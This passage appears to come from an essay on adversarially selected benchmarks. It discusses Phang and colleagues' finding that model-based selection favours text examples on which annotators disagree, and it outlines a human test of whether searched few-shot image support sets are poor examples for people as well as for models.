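Phang and colleagues found that selection can favour questions on which people disagree. Five crowdworkers had labelled each validation example in the two sentence tests, and at least three had to agree. Examples selected using stronger models had lower agreement. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. If three out of five people chose the official label for every example, a typical person would score 60%, so a model that scored 60% would do no worse than a typical person. They suggest collecting more answers for such examples and testing whether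 models can predict how people's answers split.

For few-shot images, the human test would have to account for what people already know. Most people can recognise a telephone without a support image, so the test should replace class names with meaningless labels and preferably use unfamiliar classes, such as species of fungi. Participants would classify the same queries with random support sets and with sets found by search. If their accuracy fell from 90% with the random sets to 40% with the searched sets, the searched images would be poor examples for people as well as for models. If it stayed near 90%, the searched sets would contain enough information for a person, and the failure would be a weakness of the model.
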